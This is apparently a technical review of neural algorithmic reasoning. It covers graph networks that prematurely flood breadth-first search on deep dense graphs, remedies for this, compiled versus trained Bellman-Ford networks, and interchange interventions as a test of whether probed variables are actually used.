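In the training graphs the degree input averages 0.62, and only 0.4% of nodes have a value of 1.5 or more. All nodes in the clique chains are at or above the training maximum of 1.88. Earlier work gave no reason to expect this to cause problems. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) separated changes in size from changes in degree by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Its reasoner, trained with four neighbours per node and tested with eight, still solved every breadth-first search. But the graphs had 32 nodes and were only a few hops deep, too shallow for a late flood, and the network had no degree input.

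The 17 networks that passed the deep tests also have the fault. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi artificially raised the input on the clique chains, the failing networks began to flood at values between 1.4 and 2.0. Five of the six healthy networks they examined flooded between 2.2 and 2.9; three of the six had been trained by another method, described below. On random graphs of 800 nodes with 33 neighbours each, which are only three hops deep, the 23 networks found the right parent for 26% of nodes on average, compared with 22% for always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour. Fixing the input at 1.0 made every network exact on these graphs too. A "healthy" network is therefore just one whose input stayed below its flooding threshold on the test graphs.

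### Counting steps or drifting

A hidden state that triggers a flood after a certain number of steps might count steps regardless of the input, with a high degree only making the readout act on the count. Alternatively, the state might drift towards "reached" only while the degree input is unusually high.

In the switch test, the network runs for *k* steps with the degree input at a typical value of 1.0, and then receives the true input. If the flood normally begins at step $t^*$, the two explanations predict different onsets:

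$$\text{counting: } \max(t^*,\, k+1) \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } k + t^*$$

A counter keeps running during the typical steps, while a drifting state neither drifts further nor recovers. For seed 13, $t^*$ is 16, so after 32 typical steps the flood should come at step 33 if the cause is a counter and at step 48 if it is drift. The median flood came at step 40.

The transplant test starts a new run with the true input, but gives the unreached nodes hidden states taken from step *k* of a run with the typical input. The flood should then come *k* steps early if the network is counting steps, but at the usual time if its state is drifting. As a control, the researchers transplanted states from a run with the true input. All six networks then flooded *k* steps early, as expected under both explanations.

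Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi scored each result from 0 (drift) to 1 (counting) and decided in advance that a median of 0.75 or more would mean counting and 0.25 or less would mean drift.

| Seed | Exact-timing radius on the longest chains | Nodes declared early | Switch | Transplant | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 92% | 0.33 | 0.33 | between |
| 0 | 11 | 81% | 0.40 | 0.44 | between |
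| 13 | 16 | 74% | 0.27 | 0.29 | between |
| 16 | 19 | 55% | 0.12 | 0.17 | drift |
| 22 | 24 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.18 | drift |
| 2 | 25 | 22% | −0.38 | 0.25 | drift |

No network met the criterion for counting. Three drifted and three fell between drifting and counting, so the overall result is mixed under the researchers' rule. They don't exclude that some part of the state keeps a count.

In seed 13, the state seems to move toward the flooding threshold even during typical steps. After the 32 typical steps, the flood needed only 8 further steps instead of 16, as if half the distance had already been covered. At that pace, the network would flood at about step 64 without any high input. But with the input held at 1.0, it stays exact for 108 hops, so the state must slow down or stop before it reaches the threshold. Higher inputs bring it there sooner, with the flood beginning after 48 steps at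 an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi fitted a linear probe for the step number to the hidden states. The states of an untrained GRU already encode the step number, so a successful probe would not show that the model had learned a counter.

### Nodes that the search has not touched

By the earlier hop-distance argument, no information from the source can have reached nodes more than *t* hops away by step *t* in this processor. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tracked the readout's score for these nodes, and fed the true mask into the network at every step so that false declarations could not influence it.

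Under the high inputs that make a network flood, the median score rose steadily and crossed the threshold for "reached" near the step at which the flood began. Under the typical input, it stayed below the threshold. In each of the six networks, the median score rose at most a fifth as much between steps 2 and 20 at an input of 1.0 as it did at 1.9.

The linear readout's score therefore tracks the search on training graphs, but on unreached nodes in a dense graph it rises with the degree input and elapsed time, neither of which contains information about the source. A probe fitted on small graphs could have the same flaw, since the readout's direction fits the training graphs perfectly but misleads on the chains. Another linear direction might still separate reached from unreached nodes on the chains, and fitting a new probe directly on them would show whether one exists.

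*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) describes a related problem in language models that carry a state from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. These models often fail on texts longer than their training texts, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute to the models reaching states that never occurred in training. Brief further training from a wider range of starting states extended the workable length from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

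### The benchmark's own networks

A fault in a specially built processor with an unnecessary input might be of little wider interest, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained three of SALSA-CLRS's own baselines with the benchmark's code and hints: the graph isomorphism network (GIN), the pointer graph network (PGN) and a recurrent network called RecGNN. None receives the degree or feeds its predictions back. They considered only training runs that fitted the hints, meaning that on random 16-node graphs, fewer than 1% of nodes were reached too early and fewer than 1% were reached late or never.

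On the longest clique chains, 3 of 7 fitting GIN networks marked nodes as reached too early, as did 1 of 10 PGNs and none of 8 RecGNNs. The researchers had predicted at most one such network of each type, so their explanation based on the degree input does not cover these cases. The pattern also differs, because each of the four networks floods at a nearly fixed step (18, 39 and 94 for the GINs and 28 for the PGN), with the same median on the largest mazes as on the longest chains. A step counter would behave this way, but nobody has yet intervened on these networks' hidden states to test whether they contain one.

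The GIN that floods at step 18 also floods on the benchmark's released test graphs. On triangulations of 1,600 nodes, it declared nodes early in 199 of the 200 graphs examined, starting at step 18 or 19. The researchers also checked six other released test sets, but these could hardly have exposed the problem because their runs average between 4 and 13 steps. None of the four networks declared a node early on triangulations of 800 nodes, where the search ends at about the step when the earliest of these floods begins.

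These networks can also track one variable correctly while getting another wrong. On the longest chains, all eight fitting RecGNNs tracked the reached set almost perfectly, with under 1% of nodes early and under 1% late, but their separate output for the parents was right for only 48% of nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not investigate why.

### What removes the flood

Each row of this table except the second describes 23 separate training runs of the GRU processor:

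| Change | Networks that fail on the deep chains (of 23) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Degree input fixed at 1.0 during testing | 0 |
| Training without the degree input | 0 |
| 200 dense graphs, up to 15 hops deep, added to training | 0 |
| 2,000 dense graphs, at most 7 hops deep, added to training | 0 |
| 2,000 sparse graphs, up to 26 hops deep, added to training | 1 |
| State detached after every step | 0 |
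| State detached after every second step | 7 |
| Progressive loss | 5 |
| Random initial states | 1 |

The dense graphs of at most 7 hops are no deeper than the deepest original training graphs, so the repair did not require longer runs. Covering the missing range of degrees doesn't fully explain the repair either, because the added graphs have degree inputs only up to about 2.25, and the networks trained on them also solved random graphs with inputs up to 4.6.

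Normally, the error at a late step adjusts the weights through all the earlier steps that shaped the hidden state. If the state is detached after every step, each error adjusts the weights only through the step in which it occurs. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) conjectures that cutting training signals in this way makes shortcuts harder to learn, and the result of 0 floods against 6 fits that conjecture.

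Results from two variants of the processor suggest that it is not a general remedy. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input but summed the neighbours' states and masks instead of averaging them, 15 of 23 networks failed with ordinary training and 10 of 23 with detachment. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it can reintroduce information about the degree. Some of these networks flooded, while others declared nodes late or never. The second variant replaced the GRU with a simpler update, which adds the message to the old state and rescales the result. All 23 networks with this update failed under both training methods.

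The evidence for detachment is also statistically weak. With the original processor, six seeds gave different results under the two methods, and all six favoured detachment. If each of these seeds were equally likely to favour either method, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031. Correcting for the paper's eight main comparisons raises this to 0.16. The harm from replacing averages with sums remains significant after the correction, as does the advantage of detachment on the benchmark's random graphs of 800 nodes.

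The last two rows test remedies from earlier work on networks that repeat the same computation. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a progressive loss to prevent a network from counting its own iterations. Training with this loss runs the network for a random number of steps, then teaches it to improve on the state it has reached. Five floods remained, which is less surprising if these floods are mostly not due to counting. Random initial states come from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), which found that networks do better on harder problems if they settle into the same final behaviour from any starting state.

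### Several update rules fit the same hints

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. A telltale sign is that the behaviour on other data depends on the random seed, as it does here.

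A simplified flooding rule shows how the hints permit this. Breadth-first search updates its reached set *r* by

$$r_i^{(t)} = \max_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} r_j^{(t-1)}$$

Suppose a second rule does the same but also keeps a number $a_i$ for each node, starting at 0:

$$a_i^{(t)} = a_i^{(t-1)} + c(x_i), \qquad \text{declare } i \text{ reached if } a_i^{(t)} \ge 1$$

Let *c* be 1/16 when the degree input is 1.9, and smaller when the input is lower. No training graph is deeper than eight hops, so $a_i$ is at most one half when the search ends and has never changed a declaration. So both rules give identical hints on all 6,000 graphs. On a clique chain with a degree input of 1.9, the second rule floods at step 16.

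Checking more steps would not guarantee that the network stays correct on later ones. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* that a network's decoded answer cannot change again if the total distance its state still has to travel is smaller than the distance to the nearest state with a different answer. If that remaining distance is unlimited, however, no finite run of correct answers guarantees the next one. Their example is a state that moves by a constant amount each step and eventually crosses a boundary, much like $a_i$.

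*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for graph networks in general, whenever large graphs contain local patterns that are absent from the small ones, some choice of weights solves every small graph and fails on the large ones. Mahdavi and colleagues object that this analysis has little bearing on algorithmic tasks, where so many rounds of messages pass that a node's "local" surroundings often include the whole graph. The objection has less force here, because a node's own degree is already a pattern that the training graphs hardly contain. The experiments also show that ordinary training finds a flooding solution in about a quarter of runs, which an existence proof cannot establish.

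*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* shows that underspecification can be avoided for Bellman-Ford. Its simplest case is a toy network with five parameters. Any weights that give this network nearly correct distances on a specific set of eight paths, each with one or two edges, must approximate a Bellman-Ford step on every graph.

A probe can decode every step perfectly on graphs like the training graphs without showing which rule the network follows. The six flooding networks would pass this test without errors, and so would a network that had learned breadth-first search exactly. A better test would fit the probe on small graphs and report its exact-timing radius on graphs that are both deep and dense. It would also vary any input that the algorithm ignores, which should not change the reached set.

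Researchers have demonstrated premature floods only in breadth-first search, where the reached set makes it easy to see when a node is declared reached too early. In Bellman-Ford or Prim's algorithm, a similar drift might shift a distance or a key slightly at each step, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary imprecision.

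## Trained networks compared with networks built from the algorithm

The flooding networks matched every hint on their training graphs without having learned the rule, so matching the trace does not show that a network has learned the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) built graph networks that certainly run the algorithm, because they wrote it into the weights instead of training the networks. They call this neural compilation, and it is the graph-network counterpart of what *Tracr* does for transformers. They then examined how closely trained networks resemble the compiled ones.

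### Writing Bellman-Ford into the weights

The processor is GATv2, a graph attention network. Each node gives every neighbour a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the node receives the weighted average of its neighbours' values. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv*, part of a widely used software library, documents the standard form:

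$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\Theta_s h_i + \Theta_t h_j + \Theta_e e_{ij})\right)}{\sum_k \exp\!\left(a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\Theta_s h_i + \Theta_t h_k + \Theta_e e_{ik})\right)}, \qquad h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Theta_t h_j$$

The vector $e_{ij}$ holds the edge's features, here its weight. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The CLRS version also adds a linear function of the node's own state.

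The compiled Bellman-Ford network needs only four numbers per node:

$$h_i = \left[\,\text{distance},\ \text{visited},\ \text{predecessor},\ \text{own identity}\,\right]$$

The last two are positions between 0 and 1, as in the benchmark's node numbering. At each step, attention has to pick the visited neighbour *j* with the smallest $d_j + w_{ji}$. A softmax can do this almost exactly if the score is that sum multiplied by a large negative constant. With a constant of −1,000, a route that is 0.01 shorter than another gets about 22,000 times the attention weight. Neighbours that the search has not visited get scores so low that their attention weight is negligible, and a node with no visited neighbours selects itself and so keeps its state.

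In the four-node example, let s, a, b and c have the positions 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Nodes b and c then go through these states:

| Round | State of b | b selects | State of c | c selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, visited, 0, 0.5 | s | –, not visited, 0.75, 0.75 | itself |
| 2 | 3, visited, 0.25, 0.5 | a | 7, visited, 0.5, 0.75 | b |
| 3 | no change | a | 6, visited, 0.5, 0.75 | b |

The output decoder finds the node whose position is closest to the stored predecessor. It multiplies the absolute differences by a large negative constant, again about −1,000, and applies a softmax. On a graph of 64 evenly spaced positions, an error of 0.008 in the third entry is enough to make the decoder choose the wrong node. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this dependence on single numbers a scalar bottleneck.

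Compiled breadth-first search works the same way but has no distance entry. A node selects the visited neighbour with the lowest position, which reproduces the benchmark's rule for breaking ties.

The Bellman-Ford network has about 500 parameters, and the same pattern extends to the usual 128-entry states. To make compilation easier, Saldyt and Kambhampati changed the standard network to let edge weights enter the values that nodes pass on, and they added a bias for every pair of nodes to the attention scores. The bias matrix has a fixed size, so a network that uses it cannot run on graphs larger than the size it was built for.

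### Effectiveness and faithfulness

Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguish a trained network's effectiveness, which is how often its final answers are right, from its faithfulness, which is how far its internal workings match the algorithm's. They measure faithfulness by the accuracy of the predicted trace and by the agreement between the network's attention and the choices the algorithm would make. They also treat perfect accuracy on larger graphs as necessary for faithfulness, since any error means that training missed some part of the algorithm.

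The distinction also matters outside algorithmic tasks. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, discusses simplified components that replace parts of a model. Such a component can closely match the original part's outputs on familiar data but use a different mechanism, so it may generalise differently to unfamiliar data.

For the baselines, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks. These are the accuracies on test graphs larger than the training graphs, with the standard deviation across runs and the best run in brackets:

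| Training | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 94.8% ± 7.2 (99.7%) | 86.6% ± 6.0 (92.2%) | 11.8% ± 3.5 (21.0%) |
| Without traces | 98.7% ± 1.0 (100%) | 90.1% ± 1.2 (91.8%) | 16.5% ± 2.5 (20.6%) |

On graphs of the sizes used in training, all three algorithms reach about 99% with traces, so depth-first search fails only on larger graphs.

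Training on the trace evidently isn't necessary for good answers on the first two algorithms. It is less clear whether it does harm, because the upper row pools runs with slightly different settings for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, including runs with and without a penalty on large weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute part of the lower averages and larger spread to this pooling.

Faithfulness was poor even where effectiveness was high. Networks trained with traces predicted them well only in the early steps, for both breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Their attention only slightly resembled the algorithm's choices at the start of a run and became less similar as the run continued. Across runs, neither measure of faithfulness correlated strongly with accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker for ordinary Bellman-Ford networks, because most of them scored within a few points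 of one another, which makes any correlation hard to see.

The decline on breadth-first search is odd, because a network that gives nearly every node the right parent at the end has presumably kept track of which nodes the search has reached. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the information may be present but the hint decoder may fail to extract it. The last step of the search allows a check, because the true hint for the parents is then identical to the output. If the output decoder gets a parent right and the hint decoder gets it wrong from the same hidden state, the state contains the parent and the hint decoder failed to extract it. For earlier steps, a newly trained probe could test whether the hidden state contains the information. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's finding that networks treat hints and output almost as separate tasks makes a faulty hint decoder a serious possibility.

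### Path lengths outside the hidden state

In the standard formula, edge weights appear in the attention coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$, but the value passed from *j* to *i* is $\Theta_t h_j$, which doesn't include the weight of the edge between them.

If attention is sharp, as in the compiled network, each node selects exactly one neighbour. In round 1 of the four-node example, a and b both select s, so they receive the same vector, although one edge weighs 1 and the other 4. Neither node's new state can contain its distance, because the edge weight affects only which neighbour the node selects. The standard network can therefore select neighbours as Bellman-Ford does or accumulate distances, but with perfectly sharp attention it cannot do both inside the processor.

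Saldyt and Kambhampati name two ways in which a trained network might get around this. One is to pass information about the weights through soft attention. If b splits its attention between s and itself, the proportions of the mixture can depend on the edge weight, and b's state then contains some information about that weight. However, softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the mixture conveys more about how a node's options compare than about how long any of them is.

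The network may instead leave the addition to the decoder. In the benchmark's code, the pointer decoder receives the encoded edges as well as the states of both nodes, so it can use an edge weight that the processor never stored. For a route with several edges, the decoder still needs some record of the earlier ones, so it can't fully replace the accumulation.

When Saldyt and Kambhampati let edge weights enter the values, average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7% and the standard deviation fell from 6.0 to 1.4. The best run hardly changed (92.2% and 92.7%). They conclude that the change makes good solutions easier to find. But the 86.6% baseline is the figure from the table above that pools runs with different settings, and the unmodified network reached 90.1% when trained without traces, so much of the gain could come from the mixture of settings.

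Very small networks give clearer support because they mostly lack the room for a workaround that a network with 128 entries per state has. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks with only four entries per state from 1,024 random seeds. On Bellman-Ford, the standard architecture averaged 39.0%, with a best run of 59.1%, while the modified one averaged 74.4%, with a best run of 88.8%. Even the best run was far from the exact solution that the compiled network of the same size contains, which shows that training can fall far short of what an architecture can express.

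For anyone who probes a GATv2 reasoner, the location of the distances has practical consequences:

- A probe that fails to find a node's distance in its state doesn't show that the reasoner ignores distances. The reasoner may hold them in a mixture that a linear probe reads badly, or complete the sum only in the decoder.
- A probe that succeeds may be reading the attention mixture, which correlates with distance on graphs like the training graphs. Testing it on graphs where all routes are longer would separate the two.
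- A probe for parents that sees only the two nodes' states has less information than the reasoner's own decoder. If it also receives the edge weights, it can carry out part of the Bellman-Ford step itself. The sensible course is to fit both versions and give the untrained baseline the same inputs.

None of this applies to the max-based processors of Ibarz and colleagues or to LinearPGN, whose messages include the edge features. A negative probe result on one processor therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both reach similar accuracy on the same algorithm.

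### Depth-first search and the parallel-algorithm hypothesis

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backtracks to the last node with an unexplored neighbour. It uses almost the same components as breadth-first search, but its average accuracy was 12%, compared with 95% for breadth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that training works best for algorithms in the complexity class NC. A parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve the problems in this class in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. Reachability and shortest paths are in NC. Depth-first search with a fixed order of neighbours, as in CLRS, is among the hardest problems in P, and researchers generally expect that it cannot be solved this quickly in parallel.

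Engelmayer and colleagues had already argued that graph networks waste most of their computation on sequential algorithms. Saldyt and Kambhampati tried to rule out two simpler explanations for the gap.

One difference is that breadth-first search has a shorter trace. It finishes in a few steps on the benchmark's graphs, while depth-first search must enter and leave the nodes one at a time. When breadth-first search was rewritten to expand one neighbour per step, which lengthens its trace, accuracy was still 92.9%, with a best run of 95.6%.

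The other is the amount of bookkeeping. The standard depth-first trace includes the times of each visit, the stack of open nodes and the current edge. Reducing it to parents and visited nodes, which is about what the breadth-first trace contains, left accuracy at 11.7%. Dropping the trace altogether raised it only to 16.5%.

These controls make it unlikely that either property of the trace explains the gap, but the control for length has a weakness. A network trained on the stretched trace can still compute the breadth-first answer in its first few rounds and hold it until the end, much as the insertion-sort networks did, and so avoid a long run of dependent steps. Depth-first search has no comparable shortcut, and small errors add up. A network that handled each step correctly 99% of the time would complete 128 steps (entering and leaving each of 64 nodes) without a mistake in only 28% of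 runs.

This suggests a narrower reading of the hypothesis, in which membership of NC determines only whether there is a fast way to reach the answer without following the algorithm's steps. Step-by-step execution is possible either way, because a reasoner gets one processor round for each recorded step, which is enough for a sequential algorithm. An unfaithful network can therefore still be effective on breadth-first search, whereas on depth-first search its unfaithfulness affects the final answers.

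Other results also make depth-first search look less like a fixed limit. On this task, Triplet-GMPNN averaged about 48% in tests by Ibarz and colleagues, while the method of Huang and colleagues reached nearly 100%. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) argues that common architectures can express the correct model, but that generalising to unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Its method restricts a reasoner to a finite set of states. According to Yandex Research's summary of the work, such networks reached perfect test scores on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks, including depth-first search, when trained with supervision on every state transition.

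This is consistent with the hypothesis, which concerns what training favours rather than what it can achieve. But it means the 12% figure is specific to GATv2 and its usual training. Saldyt and Kambhampati also compiled only breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, so they had no exact depth-first network to show that this architecture could do better.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a message-passing network trained on small inputs learns an algorithm for larger ones. They also prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn some algorithms. Their account depends on how well the architecture and training set fit the algorithm, not on a general claim about parallelism.

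### Many encodings of the same algorithm

The main difficulty with using the compiled network as a standard is that it is only one of many faithful implementations. Its first entry could store twice the distance if the weights that read the entry were half as large. It could also store the sum of the distance and the node's identity, since the identity is also available and later weights can subtract it. With 128 entries there are endless such variants, all executing Bellman-Ford exactly. A trained network's weights and states can therefore differ greatly from the compiled ones even when it follows the algorithm exactly.

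Saldyt and Kambhampati's results show that the compiled solutions are unusual. When they trained two compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to 81% and 82%, although the best runs stayed at 98% and 100%. The training loss was also flatter around the trained solutions than around the compiled ones, so small changes to the trained weights raised the loss less. They regard the compiled weights as artificial and did not expect training to arrive at them.

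Their two measures of faithfulness avoid the most basic form of the problem because neither compares weights or individual entries. Attention stays the same under all the re-encodings above, but more than one attention pattern can be faithful to the algorithm. In round 3 of the four-node example, b already has its final distance of 3. It can select a again and recompute 1 + 2, or select itself and keep the 3. Both choices are faithful, so a comparison that accepts only one would count the other as an error. More nodes settle as a run proceeds, so this freedom is greatest in the later steps, where the trained networks' attention differed most from the algorithm's. Scoring attention only at nodes whose distance or parent changes would remove most of the ambiguity.

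The falling trace accuracy is harder to explain away, since the correct hints are the same however a network faithfully carries out the algorithm, though the decoder could be at fault. Together, the two measures are good evidence that these networks don't proceed as Bellman-Ford or breadth-first search would, but only modest evidence that their states lack the algorithm's variables.

Researchers have no agreed standard for settling such cases. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They instead study how to determine whether two different models share an interpretation, which is the question that arises when comparing a trained reasoner with a compiled one.

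Identifying the algorithm a network uses gives much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than measuring the network's distance from a compiled solution. *Spectral Journey* (2025) did this for two-layer transformers that predict shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 nodes. It found no sign of the step-by-step methods of Dijkstra or Bellman-Ford. The models represent edges as vectors whose spacing correlates with distance in the graph, then choose the next node by the smallest spacing. This method solved 99.32% of the test problems when programmed directly, without a neural network. A network can therefore be highly effective at finding shortest paths with a method that Bellman-Ford's trace doesn't describe at all.

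Training can also produce a network that implements the algorithm. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* proves that its networks implement Bellman-Ford if training fully minimises a loss that penalises non-zero weights. These networks compute a minimum directly instead of approximating it with a softmax.

A compiled specification can also be compared with a trained network without assuming in advance how the network encodes each variable. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, turned a formal specification into a causal model, which lists the variables and how each depends on the others. They searched a trained transformer for each variable in any combination of directions, not just in single entries. To test a match, they replaced the variable's value with its value from another input, and the output changed as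 the specification predicts in 96–98% of cases.

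## Testing whether the network uses what a probe decodes

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao replaced values inside their transformer to test whether the rest of the network responds to a variable as the specification predicts. A probe cannot test this because it reads the hidden state without altering the run, so its score is the same whether later steps depend on the variable or ignore it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which decoding and use come apart completely. It adds three digits and has three hidden units:

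$$h_1 = x+y, \qquad h_2 = x+y+z, \qquad h_3 = z, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2 + 0\cdot h_3$$

The network's output copies the second unit, so deleting the other two would not change the output. A probe still recovers *x* + *y* from the first unit and *z* from the third without error, which wrongly suggests that the network adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*.

A reasoner trained on hints can easily encode variables it doesn't use, because the loss trains its state to hold every hint at every step, whether or not the next step depends on it. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's resets illustrated this for breadth-first search.

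Even if a probe decodes the trace correctly at every step, the network may still follow a different procedure. The probe shows only that the trace is one part of a state with 128 entries, and the next step may depend on the rest. Olah (2025) remarks in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, that forcing sorting algorithms to have the same memory after every step probably makes them the same algorithm, but this requires the whole memory to match.

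### Swapping a value between two runs

The test that separates decoding from use is the interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list it as one of several names for the same technique, along with activation patching and causal tracing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the donor, and store the hidden states.
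2. Run it on the base again, and at one step replace the part of the state that seems to hold the variable with the same part from the donor's run.
3. Let the run continue.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, give its variable the donor's value at the same step, and compare the results.

With the base 1, 2, 3 and the donor 4, 5, 6, an algorithm that adds *x* and *y* first would output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 after the swap. The tiny network still outputs 6 when its first unit is set to the donor's value, so that unit doesn't play the role of the intermediate sum. If the algorithm and the network give the same output after the swap for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it describes in coarser terms how the network's parts affect one another.

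Geiger and colleagues applied the test to BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Linear probes could decode the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly all the locations tested, even after correcting for selectivity. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of these locations.

### One changed distance in Bellman-Ford

In the four-node example, the edges are s–a (weight 1), s–b (4), a–b (2) and b–c (3). After step 1 of Bellman-Ford, b's distance is 4, so c's distance becomes 4 + 3 = 7 at step 2. If b's distance is changed to 2 after step 1, c's distance should become 2 + 3 = 5 at step 2.

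The 2 has to come from a donor graph. If the donor differs from the base only in the edge s–b, which now weighs 2, its own run also gives c the distance 5 at step 2. A 5 after the swap could then mean that b's state already contained c's distance. If b–c differs too, with a weight of 6 in the donor, the donor's own run gives c the distance 8. Only a network that adds the donor's distance for b to the base's edge weight should then produce 5 after the swap.

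| Distance of c after step 2 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The network uses b's distance as Bellman-Ford does |
| 7 | It ignores the part that was swapped, or gets b's distance from somewhere else |
| 8 | It passes on a value for c that b's state already contained |
| Between 5 and 7 | It combines the swapped value with another copy of the old one |
| Anything else | The swap also changed other variables, or produced a state the network cannot handle |

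A result of 7 is inconclusive for most CLRS reasoners, because they feed their predicted hints back as inputs. If b's predicted distance of 4 returns through the encoder, it can cancel the swap's effect. The researcher should therefore make the swap twice, once letting the decoder read the new state and once holding the fed-back hint at 4. If c receives 5 only in the first case, the distance reaches c through the hints.

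The swap can also distinguish two versions of Bellman-Ford that have identical traces in every ordinary run. One keeps a node's old distance unless it finds a shorter route, while the other holds the source at 0 and recomputes every other distance from the neighbours at each step. In the first version, b's distance stays at 2 after the swap. In the second, it returns to 3 through a, and c's distance rises from 5 to 6 one step later. This would test the suggestion that reasoners lose correct parents in near-ties because they redo every comparison.

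It also shows why the final output is a poor measure of the swap's effect. CLRS scores only the parents. In the version that recomputes, the final parents are the same with and without the swap, even though the network used b's distance. In the version that keeps old distances, the swap affects only b's parent, which stays s instead of changing to a, so a network that ignored the swap would still get two of the three parents right.

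The usual score has the same weakness. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If most swaps should leave the output unchanged, a network that ignores every swap will still score well. Geiger and colleagues therefore required swaps that should change the answer. For breadth-first search on dense graphs, this requirement would exclude the many swaps that replace one "reached" value with another.

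A swap can distinguish Prim's algorithm from Dijkstra's even where their stored values correlate almost perfectly. Suppose both have just taken node a, and a swap lowers b's stored value by 1. Both take b next. Dijkstra's algorithm adds b's value to the weight of the edge from b to c, so c's distance falls from 6 to 5. Prim's uses only the edge weight, so c's key stays at 3.

### Choosing what to swap

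*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) describes a compiled Bellman-Ford network in which the distance is the first of a node's four entries, so the researcher knows exactly what to swap. Replacing b's 4 with a 2 should give c the distance 5, so this network is useful for checking the testing procedure. In a trained network, the researcher doesn't know where the distance is stored, and the direction a probe finds may be the wrong thing to change.

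Suppose one entry of b's state holds its distance plus its position, and another holds its position alone. With distance 4 and position 0.5, the entries are 4.5 and 0.5, and a probe can recover the distance by subtracting the second from the first. Moving the state along the probe's direction just far enough for the probe to output 2 changes the entries to 3.5 and 1.5. This also changes b's position to 1.5, although positions lie between 0 and 1. If the network uses positions to identify parents, it may now assign c the wrong parent for a reason unrelated to distances.

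Replacing b's whole state with the donor's avoids this, giving 2.5 and 0.5, but it also transfers everything else b's state holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists both correlated variables that move together and states outside the network's normal range among the main risks of such experiments. It recommends control swaps of unrelated states. On the four-node graph, one control is a donor in which b has the same distance as in the base but a different edge to c. Another check is that a's distance should remain 1 throughout, because the route through b would have length 4.

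Even swapping in a whole state from a real run can create an unusual situation. Here, b ends up with a distance of 2 although its edge to the source still weighs 4, which no ordinary run would produce. The algorithm can handle this, but training never required the network to. A wrong response is therefore weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the decoded information than a correct response is that it does. The same caution applies to the damage that Mirjanić and colleagues caused by removing directions from LinearPGN's states, since the resulting states may have been even more unusual.

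### A quotient that the output does not read

The clearest measured gap between decoding and use comes from a transformer that does arithmetic, not from a graph network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digit position *D* counts from the right, starting at zero, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

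For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the quotient is 15.94, so the answer is 15. Following the formula would mean computing the power $B^D$ first, then the quotient, its whole part and finally the remainder. Across three training runs, the networks correctly answered 99.83% of questions on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training.

Linear probes decoded each quantity in the formula. They decoded the power from the states at the token for *D* with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and the quotient and its whole part from the same states with 0.96. They decoded the final answer at the output with 0.94. Regressions on the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* reached only 0.25 to 0.50.

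Probes on the same networks before training were less reassuring because they decoded some intermediates nearly as well. But for the power, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score. A researcher relying on both baselines would have had good reason to think the network had learned to compute the power as a step towards the answer.

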